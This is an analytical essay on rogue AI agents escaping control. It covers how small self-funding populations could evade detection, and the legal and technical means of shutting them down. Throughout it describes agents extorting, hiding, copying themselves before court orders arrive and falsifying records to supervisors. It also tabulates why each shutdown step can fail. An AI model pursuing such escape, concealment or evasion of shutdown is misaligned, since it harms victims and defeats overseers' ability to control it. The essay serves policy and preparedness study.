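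A self-funding group is harder to judge. Agents can break into poorly defended machines, install models and cooperate, and the earlier evidence on earning suggests that some could at least pay for access to a hosted model. But the published tests haven't required agents to combine these abilities for months against active pursuers. Leading models have improved since most of the tests, so the best current ones can probably do more than the figures above suggest. A small group seems plausible now if a human accomplice signs contracts and deals with banks. Whether one could persist without that help is uncertain, more because agents may be unreliable than because they lack any single skill.

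No test comes near the scale of a large criminal operation, which would have to launder tens of millions of dollars a year, manage many suppliers and survive the resulting investigations. The July incident suggests that coordinating the labour might be one of the easier parts. Becoming a rival to AI companies looks far out of reach without a state's help, because the main obstacle is getting access to hundreds of thousands of chips, which takes more than cleverness.

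These judgements could change quickly. Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. If that continued for a year, agents could handle tasks eight times as long. An agent limited to tasks that take a person a week could then complete tasks that take two months, roughly the difference between carrying out one extortion and running a small criminal business.

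### Must rogue agents keep pace with AI companies?

Ngo argued in 2024 that rogue agents would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models to stay relevant. Whether they would have to depends on what they are trying to do. An agent robbing a hospital only has to beat the hospital's defences, which may be years out of date. An agent trying to overpower governments that use the newest models would have to be about as capable as those models or have some other large advantage. The capability needed to survive is somewhere in between, because the agent's pursuers may have excellent AI while the landlord who could report it has none.

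AISI reported in 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the closed models can handle tasks two to four times as long. A population that adopted each new open model, as the post's defenders suggested, would be that far behind. One that kept the same weights for two years would fall behind by a factor of 64 (six doublings).

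A model that escaped from a leading company would start ahead of the open models, but on these figures the open models would catch up within eight months. The escaped model would then have to either fall behind or hand its money and plans to another model that might not share its goals. A population without strong views about its goals would find this handover easier, so selection might favour it. But Ngo considers arguments from natural selection fairly weak in this area, and a few years of model changes would give selection little time to work.

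A lag of some months matters most if defenders use the time well. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it in practice. A cloud company can spend that time using the newest models to look for flaws, but the owner of an old TV box probably won't. So the gap protects cloud servers, where a rogue AI would benefit most from running, better than old home devices, where it could most easily hide.

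If the leading companies alone stopped training new models while others kept releasing open ones, rogue agents could be using models as good as the defenders' within four to eight months, though they would still have far fewer processors. If everyone stopped, the gap would stay about the same, and an escaped model would no longer become obsolete.

Rogue agents could become more capable even if training stopped. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, small models did better when they had their predecessors' notes, and Guan and colleagues got much better results from an existing model by reorganising its work. Rogue agents could keep accumulating such improvements for years, but so could the people pursuing them.

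The halt would also make smaller populations matter more. While companies are racing with hundreds of thousands of chips each, 200 copies of K3 on 1,600 GPUs have no realistic chance of training a better model first. But during a ten-year halt, a group that could gather a few thousand GPUs might be the only one still trying to train a better model, so a large criminal operation could threaten the halt.

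Ngo answered that a world with the will to halt the race could easily deal with rogue agents. Enforcing a halt would help, because inspectors would have to track chips and visit data centres. But they would be looking mainly for training, so they could do their job well and still miss a self-funding group of twenty copies scattered over several countries. The group would be most likely to be discovered when it tried to gather enough chips to train a successor.

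## How hard would governments and companies pursue a rogue AI?

Twenty copies could stay hidden through a ten-year halt only if nobody searched very hard for them. Many outlawed organisations survive because eliminating them would cost more than governments will pay. A city could probably get rid of pickpockets by putting a police officer in every train carriage, but the officers' wages would far exceed the value of the stolen wallets.

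Spending to stop spam has been just as lopsided. Ross Anderson and colleagues estimated in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) that the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on preventing spam. They recommended spending less on defences and more on catching the criminals. But a company gets the full benefit of a filter it buys, while most of the benefit of a police investigation goes to other companies and other countries.

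Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) compared 171 campaigns against insurgents and found that governments tended to do better when they deployed more troops relative to the population. But no particular number of troops reliably brought victory.

The last few members of a group usually cost the most to find and do the least harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose each copy of a rogue AI does $20,000 of damage a month. Cutting the population from 200 copies to 100 would save $2 million a month, while eliminating the last two would save only $40,000. A $10 million search for those two would take more than twenty years to pay for itself, so a government that counted only the damage so far would stop looking.

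### Could anyone legally shut it down?

In the comments under *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, one participant thought it about 60% likely that people would respond very cautiously to autonomous AIs, perhaps by hunting them all down. The participant saw several reasons they might not. No country was known to forbid an AI from running by itself if it otherwise behaved legally, and a full shutdown would require dozens of governments to cooperate or someone to hack into computers abroad. The public also might not care. If the agents behaved like small companies, people who wanted them gone would have only theoretical arguments, and the participant guessed that few users would leave Facebook even if its founder turned out to be a robot.

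A short forum post, *How do you shut down an escaped model?*, discusses whether Amazon would have the right to switch off a rogue AI if someone reported one running on its cloud service. In most cases it would. Amazon's standard contract lets it suspend an account at once if the customer's use poses a security risk, and end any contract with 30 days' notice. An AI can't sign a contract, so it would have to find a person or company to sign, or use a false name, which would give Amazon another reason to close the account. The hardest case is an agent with a willing human customer who pays the bill and breaks no law.

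American courts have also let police remove software from other people's computers. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that a court had allowed the FBI to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of machines in the United States without telling the owners first. Abroad, the FBI would need the local government's help or would have to break into the machines without it. States sometimes attack each other's equipment, as the United States and Israel did with Iran's nuclear programme, but only when they think the threat is very serious.

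Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined a blunter remedy, cutting off a data centre's electricity. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law. If the companies involved refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court. Even with a court order, it would face the data centre's backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six responses:

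| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for signs of trouble | The AI's developer, or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody looks carefully |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
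| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Make network companies cut it off | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's operator | One missed connection defeats the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut off the electricity | The power company, grid operator or government | The site has backup power, or the AI has machines abroad |

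Their example is a single agent in a rented part of one data centre. It has broken into a few hundred organisations, takes payments disguised as consulting fees, and sends false records to the company that is supposed to supervise it. Several responses fail even against this one agent. To stop ten separate cells, officials would need to repeat the process in ten places. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before an order arrives. Courts take days or weeks, while the agents in the tests described earlier copied themselves in an hour or less. Officials would do much better to find most of the cells first and then shut those down on the same day.

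### What governments did about the hacks of 2026

The companies whose agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were American and easy to identify, so the American government had a chance to show how seriously it took the problem. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) describes the response up to 24 September. The FBI had not announced any investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the focus should be on people who create such models to commit crimes. The Attorney General said the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law.

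The main computer-crime law makes it hard to charge a company whose agent goes rogue. It punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody had told these agents to attack. Tucker quotes a former official who thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to its maker. But a former prosecutor thinks the government could charge a company that tested its agents recklessly and caused substantial damage.

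Politicians were more active. The White House ordered prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, and Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. The Treasury Secretary opposed exempting AI companies from liability. President Trump resisted calls for more oversight but announced plans for an AI "czar" and a task force. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports calls to imprison developers.

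This makes public indifference look less likely than it did in 2024. Congress and the White House both reacted within weeks of the first disclosures, although the hacks had no reported deaths. But they mostly argued about whom to blame. Nobody had to hunt for the agents across several countries, because the companies that ran them could turn them off. If no company owned a population of agents and no person had released it, prosecutors would have nobody to charge and voters would have nobody to be angry with.

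The incidents also suggest that governments and companies could be willing to act against a rogue AI but slow to detect it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites an outside laboratory's finding that agents had been probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March, before the July attack made the subject widely known. The public record is also incomplete. Mawson reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, while OpenAI alone had disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside websites.

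### Who would do the hunting?

In criminology's routine activity theory, a crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target, with nobody present who can protect the target. Later versions add "handlers", who can restrain the offender, and "place managers", who control the place where the crime happens. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply this to AI agents. An agent under test has a handler, the company that runs it. Once the agent has escaped, its pursuers have to rely on the security staff who protect its victims and on the companies that own the machines it uses.

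Cloud companies have reasons to look for rogue AIs among their customers. A rogue AI may pay with stolen money, attack other customers or expose the company to lawsuits. The company needs no warrant to check its own accounts and machines, though privacy promises and encryption limit what it can see. A company that supplies the AI's model can see even more. Small hosts that depend on customers other companies reject have a reason not to look, and some governments might shelter these hosts.

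Defenders can also use AI. A company could have thousands of agents read records that no human team would have time for, and these agents wouldn't need to hide or earn money to keep running. If defenders ran 10,000 copies of a model as good as the one the rogue agents used, the copies would outnumber a population of 200 rogue agents by fifty to one. This advantage would help most on machines the defenders are allowed to inspect. One participant in the 2024 thread thought a full defence might require measures that organisations would refuse to take, such as releasing controlled agents that commit crimes so that fewer opportunities are left for the rogue agents.

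A large rogue AI operation would also attract attention, as Ngo argued, and running even twenty copies of Kimi K3 would cost more than $3 million a year. But legitimate start-ups spend that much, so the operation would probably be investigated only if something else looked wrong.

The argument for strong pursuit is most convincing if governments have already agreed to pause AI development. They would then share a belief that the danger is real and, as Ngo argued, could restrict rogue agents too. The participant who imagined agents committing crimes for the defenders agreed that this would reduce the risk, but guessed that powerful AIs in the wild might still make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. On this view, even small groups that nobody would otherwise pursue matter, because they could undermine the pause.

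### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that the research institute RAND ran, starting in spring 2025, to test how officials might react to an emergency. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former holders of such senior posts, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, while nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts.

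In the first half, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread worldwide, are taking over factories, and don't communicate.

In the first half, the players could not settle on a response without knowing who had attacked. If it was China, they would see an act of war and want to deter or pre-empt a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help within days to close networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its cooperation at the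 same time. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and disabling dangerous robots.

Once they knew the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to strike back and to work with other countries, including China. They didn't know how to strike back, and their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. They wanted backup systems for food, finance and health care, and a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

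The exercise suggests that officials would be willing to do a great deal after a deadly attack. It is weaker evidence of how hard they would pursue agents that had killed nobody, and players can recommend a shutdown without facing anyone who lost a job because of it. The organisers also made the task easier by telling players who was responsible. A real population of rogue agents that lived by extortion might look like an ordinary ransomware crew. Police could spend months looking for human culprits, and a government might blame the country where the servers were located.

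### Three extreme options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three ways the United States could try, alone and at short notice, to stop an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity. It finds none of them reliable.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power lines below. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The damage is also hard to predict, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be similarly well shielded. The pulse would probably damage the power grid more than the AI's processors, leaving people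 without electricity while the AI recovered from backups. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet, by interfering with the systems that direct its traffic or physically disconnecting important equipment. This might slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but it would also disrupt essential services everywhere. The internet has so many routes that some would probably stay open, and copies already on a machine could keep running there.

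The third option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. This would be much more precise, and its drawbacks would be small if it worked. But nobody has shown that it would work against a sophisticated opponent, and the programs might themselves escape control.

Vermeer deliberately considers only the worst cases and leaves out local measures such as cutting off one data centre. Nobody would set off a nuclear weapon, or even shut down the internet for a day, to remove twenty copies of an AI that were stealing money. Governments would have to rely on the ordinary tools in the table above, which Colgan and colleagues find slow and legally uncertain. A small population could therefore persist if it were too scattered for those tools to eliminate.

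### What plans exist?

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to a rogue AI into stages much like those companies already use after a computer break-in. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and verification means confirming it. Containment stops the AI from acting freely or spreading by denying it processors, networks, power, robots or factories. Neutralisation removes the threat, and recovery repairs the damage.

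Countermeasures depend on how serious the incident is. In the mildest of three classes, defenders increase monitoring, isolate particular machines and perhaps use AI against the intruder. In the middle class, governments close parts of networks and deny the AI compute. In the most serious, they shut down power and factories and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher recommends escalating gradually against an AI that resists, because it will adapt to the measures. For accidents, such as automated systems that drive each other out of control, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange.

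Containment achieves little by itself if dormant copies survive, because they can start again when the restrictions end. Officials couldn't neutralise an open model by destroying every copy of its weights, so they would have to decide when it was safe to reopen a network while knowing that someone could restart the AI the next day.

Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, which is reasonable for a paper about catastrophes that would be hard to miss. But if a small population of copies paid its bills and avoided trouble, most of the effort would go into finding them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* covers this earlier stage and proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, based on seven signs that include deception, resistance to shutdown and taking resources without permission. Level 1 means that researchers have seen such signs only in experiments.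 Level 2 means either isolated incidents in deployed products or several research findings that point to the same sign, and level 3 means repeated incidents in deployed products. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this scale well, because it began in a company's own exercises but damaged a real business.

Some preparation has become law. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that California now expects developers of leading models to identify, respond to and report loss-of-control incidents, and that a European code of practice asks them to assess and reduce the risk. These duties fall on AI companies, but a company that published an open model two years ago may not know that agents are running it on a rented machine in another country.

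Governments seem less ready than these laws suggest. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for emergency planning, and others have followed, but a published framework doesn't give an official someone to call or the authority to act. RAND's players thought the United States had neither worked out how to find infected systems and shut them down nor built the means to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology also ran two exercises and found that policymakers knew little about the possible consequences of losing control. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

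Some of the missing preparation is fairly cheap. Governments could agree in advance whom to contact in each country, how to get an urgent court order and which cloud companies would search for a known model. Backup systems for hospitals and food supplies cost more, but they would help in any large cyberattack. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know their country can survive it.

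### Would suppression be enough?

Societies live with a lot of crime that they suppress but don't eliminate. Spam still exists, but filters catch most of it, and few people demand that the police arrest every spammer. Ngo took a similar view of rogue AI in 2024. Segerie had said that society might be stuck with a malicious agent forever, which would be "pretty annoying", and that people would die. Ngo replied that such harm was incredibly small compared with the benefits of AI, and that a possible problem at some indefinite date didn't justify talk of a point of no return.

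Elimination is also worth less if it doesn't last. The campaign against smallpox cost about $300 million and ended in 1980 with the disease gone from nature. It was a bargain because countries could then stop vaccinating. After the last copy of a rogue AI stopped running, the stored weights would remain, so companies would still have to check suspicious customers and keep their detection systems running. If they have to pay for those defences anyway, suppression looks more attractive.

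The calculation changes if a small population could grow into a disaster. Suppose the last two copies in the earlier example have a one in 1,000 chance each year of growing into something that does $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the $10 million search would pay for itself in about five weeks. Even if someone restarted the AI two years later, the search would have been worth the money. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected loss is only $10,000 a year, and the search still isn't worth it. Ngo and Segerie disagree mainly about how large that chance is, and the record of human crime can't settle it, because petty criminals have never threatened to overthrow the state.

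The chance could rise while the number of copies stayed the same. If 200 copies switched to a much better open model, the number of complaints to the police might not change. Police who relied on their measures for ordinary crime would then think suppression was succeeding when it was failing. Pursuers would have to track what the agents could do as well as how many there were and how much they stole.

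Response plans may also overlook this kind of population. Stix and colleagues grade incidents by how much harm they do and how hard it is to contain. Their mildest category covers limited harm that is fairly easy to contain, and the next covers great harm that is difficult to contain. A few scattered copies that do little harm but are very hard to remove fit neither category. An agency that waits for great harm before acting would not pursue them.

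Human criminals usually give the police a reason to look for them. A ransomware crew has to attack someone to get paid, and a cartel has to traffic drugs. An AI that could pay for its computing with honest work would not need to commit crimes like these. It would have to stay fairly small to avoid notice, which would limit what it could do, but it could wait for better models, cheaper chips or a year when the people responsible for finding it had lost their funding.
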